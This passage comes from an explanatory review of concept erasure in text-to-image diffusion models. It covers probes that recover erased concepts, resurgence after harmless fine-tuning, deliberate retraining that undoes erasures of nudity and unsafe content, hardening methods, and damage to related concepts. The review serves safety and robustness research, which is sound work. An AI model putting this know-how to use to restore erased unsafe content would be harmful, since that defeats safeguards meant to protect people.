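| Cat | 74% | 10% | 76% |
| Nudity | 71% | 48% | 59% |
| Spider-Man | 24% | 4% | 55% |
| Van Gogh | 12% | 0% | 15% |
| Pikachu | 9% | 3% | 0% |
| Monet | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In these cases, random patterns brought the target back in at most 6 per cent of pictures. Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if their pattern beat the random one by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. By that rule, objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 combinations, and styles, characters and logos in 14 of 39.

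ESD-u held up better than ESD-x on most concepts, as it had in the embedding search by Lu and colleagues. But it did nothing to stop the model from generating bicycles, so editing layers other than cross-attention, as ESD-u does, doesn't guarantee that a concept stays erased either.

These figures overstate the probe's success. The researchers tried two ways of choosing where to add the pattern, and the table shows the better result for each combination. One way recovered 22 of the 67 combinations and the other recovered 37, compared with 40 for the best of both. The researchers also made some design choices after seeing test results, so they call the whole comparison exploratory.

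The detector could also give high scores to pictures that a person would reject. In four methods' bicycle pictures, repeated frames crowded out the person requested in the prompt. Pictures that narrowly failed the detector's test included cat fur without a cat, and a grey suit with a gloved hand in Spider-Man's web-shooting pose.

Shi and colleagues therefore ran a new test on cats erased with UCE, and fixed the entire procedure before generating any pictures. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures (15 per cent) with their pattern and in none with a random one. The earlier figure was 76 per cent. Part of the drop arises because the new test kept every prompt, including those on which even the original model failed. The detector found a cat in only 21 of the original model's 48 pictures. The probe recovered a third of that number, which is still well below the earlier figure.

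Human raters give better evidence that the pictures really showed cats again. Three people judged 20 pictures per condition. They recognised a cat in 12 pictures made with the pattern, compared with 2 made with the random pattern, 1 from the edited model alone and 18 from the original model. In 10 of the 20 pictures made with the pattern, the rest of the scene also matched the prompt.

A small trial on a newer model, FLUX.1-schnell, was inconclusive. After the researchers erased the English springer, a breed of dog, the detector found it in 11 of 48 pictures with their pattern and 8 of 48 with a random one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It is still unclear whether the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 hold for newer designs.

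### Whether recovery shows that the model kept the concept

Shi and colleagues warn against overinterpreting their recoveries, because the pattern carries information about the target from the original model. They leave three explanations open. The edited model may have kept a weakened response to the concept, which the pattern strengthens. The pattern may bypass the route the edit blocked. Or the model may construct the target from the information in the pattern.

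In one check, from an earlier version of the experiment, they asked a model from which ESD-x had erased cats to draw dogs. When they added the pattern for cats, a detector found cats in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 2 of 40 without it. The prompts never mentioned cats, so the pattern supplied the instruction to draw one. The edited model still had to turn a few dozen feature values, the same at every position in the picture, into an animal with a face and fur. It must have kept much of the ability to do that, but being able to draw fur, eyes and four legs is also useful for drawing dogs.

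The embedding search raises the same difficulty. It uses a technique developed for personalisation, in which users supply a few pictures of something, such as their own pet, and obtain an embedding that makes an unchanged model draw it, even if the model never saw that particular animal in training. *SuMa* (2025), a paper about an erasure method, suggests that the search rebuilds the target from the model's information about closely related concepts. When the target was a particular person, an embedding found for the edited model could fail to produce that person in the original model. An embedding that pointed to a stored likeness might be expected to work in both. But the paper reports this failure only for people's identities, and it presents the explanation as an opinion.

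How strongly a recovery counts as evidence depends on a ratio:

P(recovery | concept kept) / P(recovery | concept removed)

Suppose a probe produces the target concept in 90 per cent of models that kept it and 80 per cent of models that never learned it. If the two cases seemed equally likely beforehand, a successful probe raises the probability that the model kept the concept only from 50 to 53 per cent. With rates of 70 and 5 per cent, it would rise to 93 per cent. None of these studies measured the rate for models that never learned the concept, because that requires a model trained without it.

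Comparing erasure methods helps to show whether a search for an embedding recovers a concept the model kept or rebuilds it from general knowledge. If an embedding could rebuild any target from general knowledge, the search should have succeeded on all seven of the models that Lu and colleagues edited. It succeeded in 71.2 per cent of cases with UCE and 6.3 per cent with STEREO. General damage would explain some of the difference, since accuracy on unrelated concepts was 75.0 per cent with UCE and 52.8 per cent with STEREO. If the search's success fell in proportion to that accuracy, STEREO's expected rate would be 71.2 × 52.8 / 75.0, or about 50 per cent. The actual rate is far lower, so UCE must have left something in place that STEREO removed or made much harder to reach.

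The best evidence that a model kept a concept comes from tests that supply no information about it. Adding extra noise is one such test, since noise contains nothing about churches. With an ordinary prompt, it brought back the target in 21.9 per cent of cases for UCE and 30.7 per cent for ESD-x. The size of the effect is uncertain. Lu and colleagues searched over several noise levels, which gives a model more chances to produce the target. Shi and colleagues tested a different set of models with one attempt per picture, and their noise probe recovered objects in 9 per cent of cases.

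Ordinary prompts supply even less information than that. In the tests by Weng and colleagues, ESD and UCE still drew the target in 26.5 and 18.5 per cent of pictures when the prompt named it, so ordinary prompts are enough to show that those models could still draw it. Probes that supply information are most useful for a model such as STEREO's, which passed the ordinary test completely.

A failed probe is also weak evidence that a concept is gone, because a different probe may still recover it. Shi and colleagues limit each negative result to the pattern and strength they tested. Monet's style never returned in their main experiment, but a simpler pattern, the average difference in activity without the reduction to 30 features, restored his brushwork. In a separate comparison on erased cats, choosing different features raised recoveries from 8 to 21 out of 48. Even a concept that resists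 every probe may return after further training.

Researchers could settle much of this by running each probe on a model known to lack the concept. They could easily start with Sprigatito, a Pokémon character released after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. If an embedding search or a suitable starting grid made the unedited model draw Sprigatito as reliably as it makes an edited model draw a church, the picture would be coming from the probe. If the probe failed on Sprigatito but succeeded on the church, that would be much better evidence that the edited model had kept the concept of a church. A more exact test would apply the same probe to two models, one trained with the concept and one without, and to a copy of the first that had been edited to erase it.

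## Testing whether the erasure survives further training

People who download an open-weight model often train it further before they use it, perhaps to draw their own dog, stylised portraits or fan art. Some websites offer this kind of fine-tuning as a service. Most of these users don't want to undo an erasure, and many won't know that the model has one. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with nudity erased that someone later fine-tunes on pictures of classical sculpture or beaches. Probes that leave the weights unchanged can't show how such training will affect the erasure.

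Harmless training can bring an erased concept back. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call this "concept resurgence" in *Unstable Unlearning* and measure it for seven erasure methods.

### Seven methods and four kinds of target

The researchers erased four kinds of target from Stable Diffusion 1.4: 100 celebrities, the film character Iron Man, objects (cars, ships and birds), and unsafe content (hate, harassment, violence and self-harm). They used ESD, UCE, MACE, SalUn, SDD, EraseDiff and Scissorhands. SDD trains the model to treat the target's name like an empty prompt. EraseDiff is another fine-tuning method. Scissorhands, like SalUn, retrains only the weights that matter most for the target.

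They then fine-tuned each edited model for 1,000 steps on harmless pictures of the same general kind. For the celebrity test, they used 250 pictures of ten other people, including Jimmy Carter and Kristen Stewart. For Iron Man, they used pictures of other characters, such as Gandalf and SpongeBob. The table gives the share of pictures in which automatic detectors found the target before and after this training:

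| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 35.5% | – |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| Scissorhands | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
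| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

SDD has no result for unsafe content because the erasure left the model unable to draw anything.

The celebrity results are strong evidence that most of these models had kept what they were supposed to lose, and better evidence than a successful embedding search. Pictures of Jimmy Carter don't show what Andrew Garfield looks like, so the later training can't have taught the ESD model the faces of 100 people who weren't in the training images. The model must still have held most of that information, and the training made it available again.

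A small rise can mean that the erasure lasted or that it had hardly worked. SalUn's figure for objects rose by only eight points, but its model still drew them in 83.1 per cent of pictures before any further training. UCE's result on unsafe content has the same explanation. Its rate was 64.9 per cent on prompts the researchers had chosen because the same detector had flagged at least 7 of 10 earlier pictures, so UCE had erased little that could return.

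Iron Man came back less often than the celebrities, but he came back with every method except UCE. The test used five prompts, each with a few random seeds, so a rise from 0 to 10 per cent may come from only a few pictures. Even so, a developer who tolerated the character in 1 per cent of pictures could have accepted six of the seven models before the later training, but only the UCE model afterwards.

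On Stable Diffusion 2.1, Suriyakumar and colleagues tested ESD, SDD and UCE on every target except objects. After further training, detection of the erased celebrities rose from 29.1 to 92.9 per cent with ESD and from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent with UCE. Detection of unsafe content rose from 15.5 to 78.0 per cent with ESD. Iron Man reappeared only with SDD, in 16.7 per cent of pictures.

Much shorter training also caused resurgence. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 training steps led to a resurgence of 12 per cent. Erasing more celebrities or objects at once worsened resurgence for ESD but made no noticeable difference for the other methods.

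### Why UCE lasted longer

An easier test doesn't explain UCE's good results. The researchers fine-tuned all the parameters of the UCE models but mostly used LoRA adapters for the other methods. When they used LoRA on UCE models too, they found no resurgence. In another test, they retrained only the cross-attention layers, where UCE makes all its changes, and the erased celebrities appeared in at most 0.4 per cent of pictures.

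Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE's erasure lasts because UCE directly maps a celebrity's name to a general concept such as "a person". MACE instead edits how the model responds to the words around the name and relies on fine-tuning for the rest. They did not test this explanation separately.

UCE's durability doesn't mean that it removes more than other methods, since it did worst of all the methods in the embedding search by Lu and colleagues. A UCE model can apparently still be able to draw a target even when ordinary later training doesn't restore the link between the target and its name.

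### Erased objects that return without a request

An erased concept can also resurface when a user asks for something else. The researchers used MACE to erase five kinds of object, including cars, and then fine-tuned the model on unrelated objects. When they prompted it for "a photo of an airplane", it drew a car.

Erased objects rarely appeared unasked. Across 2,000 prompts for other objects, the highest rate was 0.77 per cent, or about 15 pictures, with SDD. The rate was at most 0.4 per cent with MACE, UCE and ESD, and the researchers found no cases with EraseDiff, Scissorhands or SalUn. But EraseDiff's erased objects had come back in 99.5 per cent of pictures when the prompt named them, so a test with direct requests doesn't predict how often a concept will appear unasked.

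### A simplified model of resurgence

To explain these results, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a very simple denoiser, a single matrix that multiplies the noisy image to predict the noise. A concept corresponds to certain directions in the space of possible images, and erasing it sets the matrix's response in those directions to zero. Later training pushes the matrix in directions that depend on the new images. Unless these are at right angles to the erased directions, part of the push restores some of the erased response. The proof gives a minimum size for this change:

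change ≥ √((1 − a_t) × γ) / (a_t × v + 1 − a_t)

Here a_t sets how much of the image remains at noise level t, as in the formula for mixing images with noise. The overlap γ (gamma) runs from 0 for directions at right angles to 1 for complete overlap, and v is the largest variance of the new images in the erased directions. (The paper's main statement of the result has an extra factor of 2, which cancels in its own proof.)

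Suppose a_t is 0.9 and γ is 0.01. The change is at least 0.03 if the new images vary considerably in the erased directions (v = 1), and at least 0.22 if they hardly vary there (v = 0.05). Lower variance reduces the curvature of the training error, meaning that the error rises more slowly as the weights move away from their best values, so the same push moves them further.

The researchers conclude that any overlap brings some resurgence. Their formula doesn't guarantee this, because γ is the smallest overlap among the directions of the new training. If one of those directions is at right angles to the erased ones, γ is 0 and the formula no longer guarantees any resurgence, although the other directions may still cause some.

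A linear model also leaves out much of how an image generator works. It has no prompts, so it can't show whether further training restored the ability to draw a face or the link between the face and a name. The formula describes weights rather than pictures, and it has no term for the erasure method, so it can't explain why UCE's erasures lasted and ESD's did not. In a real denoiser, the effect of changing one weight also depends on the other weights. The researchers say it is still an open question whether a similar result holds for nonlinear models.

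Experiments on other nonlinear networks show the same effect. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) studied image classifiers that had been made to unlearn particular training pictures. Further training on only the remaining pictures raised the classifiers' accuracy on the unlearned ones from about 50 to nearly 100 per cent.

### Other targets and kinds of training

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, trained edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten subjects in sequence, with 50 pictures of each. When the target was a golf ball, the subjects ranged from golf clubs to a piano keyboard, and the researchers filtered out any picture that contained a golf ball. A classifier then looked for the target in the models' pictures. These are some of the results before and after training on all ten subjects:

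| Target | ESD | UCE | MACE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 0% → 54% | 1% → 11% | 0% → 15% | 0% → 4% |
| Dog | 18% → 100% | 0% → 5% | 28% → 49% | 0% → 22% |
| Van Gogh's style | 8% → 44% | 31% → 53% | – | 0% → 13% |
| Nudity | 24% → 73% | – | 16% → 70% | 0% → 61% |

ESD again did badly and UCE held up well on objects. Receler also did well on the golf ball and Van Gogh, but nudity returned in most of its pictures.

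George and colleagues nevertheless list MACE and Receler as showing no revival of nudity. They count a revival only if the classifier finds the target in at least 30 per cent of pictures and the CLIP score is within 0.02 of the original model's. Both models easily exceeded the 30 per cent threshold but did not meet the CLIP condition. For a developer who wants to prevent nudity, how often the classifier finds it matters much more than the CLIP score.

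UCE's results also depend heavily on how the developer sets it up. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used UCE on the same base model and got almost the opposite results. A classifier still found golf balls in 80 per cent of pictures before any further training, while Van Gogh's style started at 11 per cent and stayed below their 30 per cent threshold for revival. They suspect that differences in UCE's settings explain the discrepancy. Anyone relying on UCE's record of durability would therefore have to test their own edit.

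UCE also ranked near the top in a wider comparison of eleven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Alam and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models on everyday photographs, art, medical scans and pictures with captions in Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi, then tested them with prompts for unsafe content. After full fine-tuning on everyday photographs, RECE ranked first and UCE second, while AdvUnlearn and Forget-Me-Not came last. The ranking is easier to interpret than the scores, because a model whose safety doesn't change gets 0.5 out of 1.

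STEREO ranked only ninth of the eleven, although it had resisted the embedding search far better than UCE. Resisting probes is evidently different from resisting later training, so a developer who plans to release a model's weights has to test for both.

For every method, training with captions in other languages harmed safety more on average than training on art or medical scans. Most methods' erasure survived LoRA better than full fine-tuning, but LoRA can still undo it. Suriyakumar and colleagues used LoRA in the tests that brought back almost all of the celebrities ESD had erased.

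The loss of safety is easy to miss because the same training often improves the pictures. After fine-tuning, AdvUnlearn's FID improved by 57 points and its pictures matched their prompts better, so someone who checked only these two measures would think the update had gone well.

Alam and colleagues also tested a few methods on two newer models, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. UCE's erasure again outlasted ESD's on both, so the difference isn't limited to the oldest versions of Stable Diffusion.

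### Hardening a model after erasure

Several groups have tried to make erasures last. Aladawi and colleagues propose an extra step that takes about six minutes and works with any erasure method. The developer chooses concepts that look like the target, such as pearls and eggs for a golf ball, and records the denoiser's internal activity while it processes noisy images with prompts for those concepts. The developer then computes the main directions of that activity and trains the erased model a little further, removing from each update any part that lies along those directions.

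The method can't guarantee that later fine-tuning won't undo the erasure, although the paper says it does. The method restricts only the developer's updates during the hardening step, and someone who downloads the model can change the weights in any direction.

The tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 show a real but limited benefit. The researchers used ESD-u to erase each target, trained the models on ten related subjects as George and colleagues had done, and checked them at ten points, numbered 0 to 9. They compared their method with Meta-Unlearning, a 2025 method that simulates hostile fine-tuning during the erasure. It trains the model so that such fine-tuning would also destroy related, harmless concepts, which makes the target harder to recover. The table shows when each target revived and the highest share of pictures in which the classifier found it:

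| Protection | Van Gogh's style | Golf ball |
|---|---|---|
| None | Point 6; 71.4% | Point 1; 75.0% |
| Hardening step | No revival; 28.6% | Point 4; 40.0% |
| Meta-Unlearning | Point 7; 35.2% | No revival; 22.5% |

"No revival" overstates the result, because the hardened model reached 28.6 per cent for Van Gogh, just below the classifier's threshold of 30 per cent. Golf balls still returned with the hardening step, but later and less often.

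Aladawi and colleagues suggest that hardening suits styles, which they think are spread across many layers, and that Meta-Unlearning suits objects, which they think are more concentrated. They tested only one style and one object, which is too few to establish this. Meta-Unlearning also takes about two hours and uses more than three times as much graphics memory. Its self-destruction may affect legitimate users too, because nothing in the model distinguishes their fine-tuning from an attempt to restore the target.

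### Training with later changes in mind

ResAlign, the method of Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, treats later training as part of the erasure problem. It minimises

harm now + α × damage + β × (harm after fine-tuning − harm now)

"Harm" measures how well the model predicts the noise in sexual images, and "damage" measures how far its predictions for harmless prompts have moved from the original model's. The numbers α and β set the importance of each part. To estimate the last term, ResAlign repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model for a few steps and calculates how to change the starting weights so that less harm returns. It varies the images, the number of steps and the type of fine-tuning, because no one can know in advance what future users will do.

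The researchers applied ResAlign to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the result for 200 steps on selected harmless pictures from one of two collections, DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB. With sexual prompts from I2P, the original model produced sexual images 36.0 per cent of the time. The rates for the erased models were:

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
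| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

ResAlign was still safer after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ than ESD was before fine-tuning. Some of the erased content still returned, and the rate of 6.9 per cent is many times ResAlign's starting rate. General picture quality fell slightly, with FID rising from 16.90 to 18.18, and users could still teach the model new subjects almost as well as before.

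Most of the improvement came from varying the simulated fine-tuning. Without any simulation, the rate after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ was 22.7 per cent. Simulating one fixed kind of fine-tuning reduced it only to 18.3 per cent, while varying the pictures lowered it to 3.2 per cent. Varying the other settings as well gave the final 1.9 per cent.

ResAlign also worked on four other models. After fine-tuning, the rate of sexual images on SDXL rose from 3.3 to 4.4 or 5.9 per cent, depending on the pictures used. On PonyDiffusion, a popular community-made model, it rose from 2.3 to 4.5 or 6.7 per cent. These tests used LoRA, which may be gentler than the full fine-tuning in the main experiment.

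Li and colleagues think ResAlign works by finding weights around which the harm measure has low curvature, so that a small change in the weights restores little of the erased concept. This is consistent with the account of Suriyakumar and colleagues, in which low curvature made resurgence worse, because they refer to the curvature of the error on the new pictures. When that curvature is low, later training can move the weights further. The explanation for ResAlign assumes that later training makes small changes in random directions, which real fine-tuning doesn't necessarily do.

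*Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces DiMUM, another method meant to resist relearning. The paper also describes DiMRA, a form of retraining that reversed the leading fine-tuning methods, and reports that DiMUM withstood it better than those methods did.

### Deliberate reversal

Deliberately training a model towards an erased concept can usually restore it. Liu and Zhang (2025) tested this in *Erased or Dormant?*, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ten kinds of object. A recognition program found the objects in 74.9 per cent of the original model's pictures. ESD reduced this to 0.5 per cent and UCE to 11.2 per cent, but retraining raised the rate to as much as 76.7 per cent for ESD and 58.3 per cent for UCE. UCE held up much less well here than it had after training unrelated to the erased concept.

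Liu and Zhang take the recovery as evidence that the erased concepts remained in the models. That may be true, but their experiment can't show it, because retraining towards a target can also teach a model something new, as fine-tuning did with the Pokémon character Sprigatito. It would be fairer to measure how much less training an erased model needs to produce the concept than a model that never learned it.

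Newer methods don't necessarily resist deliberate reversal better. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that after retraining meant to undo the erasure, its own method's success rate at erasing Van Gogh's style fell from 99 to 0 per cent, while the older AdvUnlearn's fell from 92 to 72.5 per cent.

A small amount of unsafe material can have a similar effect even when it is included accidentally. When Li and colleagues mixed sexual images into harmless training data, models treated with most erasure methods generated unsafe images almost as often as the original model once the sexual images made up 20 per cent of the data. ResAlign remained considerably safer, though its rate also rose. The researchers doubt that any method can fully resist harmful training data, because a capable generator can always learn the unwanted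 content as a new subject.

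## Measuring what else the model has lost

In *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), Amara, Humayun and colleagues used MACE to erase "cat" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then prompted the edited model for a tiger on a rocky outcrop under a blue sky. It drew the landscape without the tiger. Testing whether the model still draws cats would not have revealed this loss.

### How erasure damages other concepts

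Much of the damage comes from overlap between related concepts. "Cat" and "tiger" have similar text embeddings, and the layers that generate a cat's fur and legs also generate a tiger's, so editing the model to erase one affects the other.

The damage also depends on which concept replaces the target. In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) erased ten concepts with the same method and settings, varying only the replacement. Replacements that overlapped with the target did little damage but left more of the target behind. Unrelated replacements suppressed the target more strongly but did the most damage, especially to closely related concepts. The best compromise on average was a sibling, a concept from the same category without the target's defining features, such as a dog in place of a cat. Unrelated replacements probably do more damage because steering "cat" towards "sky" changes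 the weights more than steering it towards "dog", and other animals depend on the same weights.

Many methods replace the erased concept with an empty prompt. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* that this is a bad choice for nudity because it disrupts the related concept "person". An empty prompt contains no person, so the edit pushes the model away from depicting people as well as nudity.

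A replacement that works for one target may fail for another, because some concepts are more sensitive to it. Zhang and colleagues took 100 celebrities, 100 objects and 100 artists' styles, and copied one cross-attention layer at a time from the erased model into the original to see which layers weakened the target. For celebrities, a few layers accounted for most of the effect. For objects and styles, the effect was spread over more layers, and more of the target tended to survive.

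### From synonyms to unrelated objects

A thorough test covers concepts at several distances from the target. The nearest are synonyms, which belong to the target, so a model that draws a cat for "kitten" has failed to erase cats. Similar concepts such as tigers come next, then unrelated ones. Amara and colleagues used CLIP to check how often pictures showed what the prompt had asked for. The first three columns below come from tests on ten objects and the last from a separate test on 15 artists:

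| Method | Erased object | Synonyms | Similar objects | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 69.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 61.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 22.8% |

UCE did the least damage, but it also erased the least. The other four methods all lost about 20 points on similar objects, even though ESD left the target in three times as many pictures as Receler did. For artists, Receler and AdvUnlearn did much more damage than the rest.

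Erasing a concept can lower the quality of pictures of other concepts, even when their subjects remain recognisable. After UCE erased cats, an automatic score for freedom from visible defects fell from 87.7 to 72.4 on related animals. Amara and colleagues also showed 11 people pairs of pictures of retained concepts, one from the original model and one from an edited model. The participants preferred the original model's pictures for overall quality and found fewer distortions in them.

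Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, tested a wider range of targets: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 brand logos and 7 kinds of unsafe content. They also described each target without naming it. A dog, for example, became a loyal companion with a wagging tail that is eager for a walk. Four native English speakers checked a sample of 94 descriptions, and picked the right concept from five options in more than 90 per cent of cases. These are the results for objects on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

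| Method | Target drawn from its name | Target drawn from a long description | Random other objects drawn | Look-alike objects drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.3% | 76.8% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 26.2% | 93.4% | 86.0% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 29.5% | 91.6% | 79.4% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 38.3% | 87.8% | 74.6% |

MACE almost eliminated the target when the prompt named it, but the target still appeared in nearly 30 per cent of pictures when the prompt described it. All three methods damaged pictures of objects that look like the target more than pictures of random objects. The order of the methods fits the findings on replacements, because UCE steered each object towards its general category ("animal" for a cat), while MACE steered it towards "sky" and ESD towards an empty prompt. The methods differ in other ways, so the replacement may explain only part of the gap between them.

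Losses were much heavier for artists' styles. The original model recognisably drew the styles of artists similar to the target in 68.7 per cent of pictures. Erasing the target artist cut this to 20.0 per cent with ESD and 58.1 per cent with MACE. ESD's developers had reported little effect on other artists when they edited only the cross-attention layers.

Erasure was least effective against indirect descriptions of unsafe content. Given long descriptions, the original model produced such content in 39.4 per cent of pictures, and ESD reduced this only to 29.3 per cent.

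All these figures depend on classifiers, which may make more mistakes on an edited model's pictures. Wei and colleagues compared their object classifier with human labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.97 for the original model's pictures but averaged only 0.68 for pictures from edited models. Erasure may not fully explain the gap, because some of the edited models' pictures came from indirect prompts and may have been harder to label. Even so, a difference of a few points between two methods in *EMMA* means little.

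Attributes can also move from the erased object to another one. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) erased objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then used prompts such as "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant", where the couch was the erased object. With the original model, the plant or other second object took on the first object's attribute in 35 per cent of pictures. After erasure, this happened in 52 per cent with UCE and 61 per cent with SPM, which uses a very small adapter. When the erased object was a bench, one edited model drew a wooden bird because the cross-attention for "wooden" had shifted from the missing bench to the bird.

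Erasing a general concept also had little effect on the specific things it covers. After the researchers erased "vehicle" with each of the six methods, the models still drew cars, buses and other vehicles in more than 90 per cent of pictures when the prompt named them.

Saha and colleagues found larger losses than *EMMA* did among the concepts a model was meant to keep. The original model drew these concepts correctly in 92 per cent of pictures and the edited models in 53 to 67 per cent, with the lowest rates for concepts closest to the erased one. Most of the 5,056 prompts in Saha's study added a size, colour or material, as in "a small red wooden car", whereas *EMMA* named only the object. Longer prompts may reveal damage that short ones miss, but the two studies also used different detectors, which could account for some of the difference.

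### Counting, colours and positions

A model given a prompt for a green banana and a brown dog must draw both objects and give each the right colour. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion?*, studied whether erasing nudity harms this ability. They tested 17 edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, made with 16 methods, one of them at two settings.

They used two sets of harmless prompts. T2I-CompBench++ covers eight skills: matching colours, shapes and textures to objects, placing objects in two and three dimensions, counting, showing relations other than position, and following complex prompts. GenEval, which they ran on 12 of the edited versions, tests single objects, pairs, colours, positions and counting.

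To measure the erasure, the researchers used 200 I2P prompts for which the original model always produced nudity. They then had ChatGPT rewrite the same prompts without the nudity, so that "a naked man" became "a man", and used an image-question-answering model to score how well the new pictures matched. Changes in the table are relative to the original model's score:

| Method | Nudity removed | Average of eight skills | Rewritten prompts | FID |
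|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | – | – | 17.87 |
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | −2.9% | 18.04 |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | −1.8% | 18.24 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | −14.7% | 18.34 |
| ResAlign, set to preserve quality | 100% | −2.8% | −11.4% | 18.49 |
| ResAlign, set for safety | 100% | −5.7% | −41.4% | 18.66 |
| Receler | 95.0% | −6.7% | −4.0% | 18.18 |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | −9.2% | 17.96 |
| MACE | 89.5% | −16.6% | −36.6% | 18.82 |
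| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −36.6% | −64.5% | 18.48 |
| SalUn | 100% | −48.2% | −74.4% | 22.97 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −92.7% | 73.11 |

Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between erasure and these skills. The four most destructive methods removed all the nudity. But among the six versions that did so, the average loss of skill ranged from 2.8 to 83.7 per cent, so strong erasure doesn't have to be that destructive. Weaker erasure doesn't always do less damage either, since MACE removed less nudity than UCE but harmed these skills far more.

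The erasure test was also fairly easy, because it used ordinary prompts. UCE did well on it but badly in the embedding search by Lu and colleagues, where methods that resisted the search better usually damaged the model more in other ways. Measuring erasure with adversarial prompts might therefore show a stronger trade-off. A badly damaged model can also get a perfect erasure score. SalUn and Scissorhands often produced repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls, which contain no nudity.

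In GenEval, the edited models scored on average 36.8 per cent lower than the original on pairs of objects, 21.3 per cent lower on colours and 18.5 per cent lower on counting. SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff pull these averages down. Without them, the other nine lose about 24 per cent on pairs but only 5 per cent on colours and 6 per cent on counting, and they draw single objects as well as the original does, so their main weakness is drawing two requested objects together. The position scores are of little use because even the original model succeeded only 3.3 per cent of the time.

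The results also depend on the test. AdvUnlearn's counting score fell by 49.8 per cent on T2I-CompBench++ but by 7.8 per cent on GenEval. Small changes are hard to interpret, since 11 of the 17 edited versions scored higher at matching shapes to objects, and erasing nudity is unlikely to have improved that ability.

### Why FID and CLIP score miss the damage

AdvUnlearn's FID was 18.48, close to the original model's 17.87, although its average score on the eight skills fell by more than a third. EAP, another method in the comparison, had an FID of 17.46, slightly better than the original's, but its score for placing objects in two dimensions fell by 40.4 per cent. FID ignores the prompts, so a model that draws the brown dog well but leaves out the green banana scores only a little worse.

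FID can even improve as a model gets worse at following prompts. In *EMMA*'s tests on objects, ESD improved FID from 42.85 to 34.81 but made the model much worse at drawing objects that resemble the target. Wei and colleagues computed FID on pictures from all their prompts, many of which asked for the target. FID probably improved because the original model produced hundreds of pictures of the same object for those prompts, while the model edited with ESD produced a wider mixture that was closer to the everyday photographs in the reference set.

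CLIP score also understates the damage. EraseDiff lost 84 per cent of its average score on the eight skills, but its CLIP score on a separate set of harmless prompts fell by 43 per cent, from 0.247 to 0.140. MACE lost 36.6 per cent on the rewritten prompts but only 7.8 per cent on CLIP score. CLIP score is weak on details, such as which of two objects is green.

Developers can avoid both problems by asking specific questions about each picture, such as whether it contains a banana and whether the banana is green. The answers also show what went wrong. Amara and colleagues asked whether objects similar to the erased target were present. The answer was yes for 89.0 per cent of the original model's pictures, but for only 80.3 per cent after erasure with UCE and 67.1 per cent after erasure with MACE.

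### Erasing several concepts

In *EMMA*, erasure with ESD reduced the model's success on other objects from 94.4 to 87.8 per cent. If each of ten successive erasures reduced it by the same proportion, the success rate would fall to about 46 per cent. Real damage may not accumulate so regularly, but small losses can add up quickly when a developer erases many concepts.

Methods that erase many concepts in a single calculation can do better, as UCE did with 100 artists but not with 500. But its developers judged quality by FID and CLIP score on everyday captions, so the model could have lost many other styles well before the 100th artist was erased.

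The effect also depends on which concepts the developer combines. Amara and colleagues scored images of objects that were similar to the erased one and that the model was meant to keep, with higher scores meaning fewer defects. The average score was 71.9 when they erased an object alone, 78.3 when they also erased its synonyms, and 71.4 when they added unrelated concepts instead. Adding synonyms may help by defining more clearly what to remove, though the paper doesn't test this explanation.

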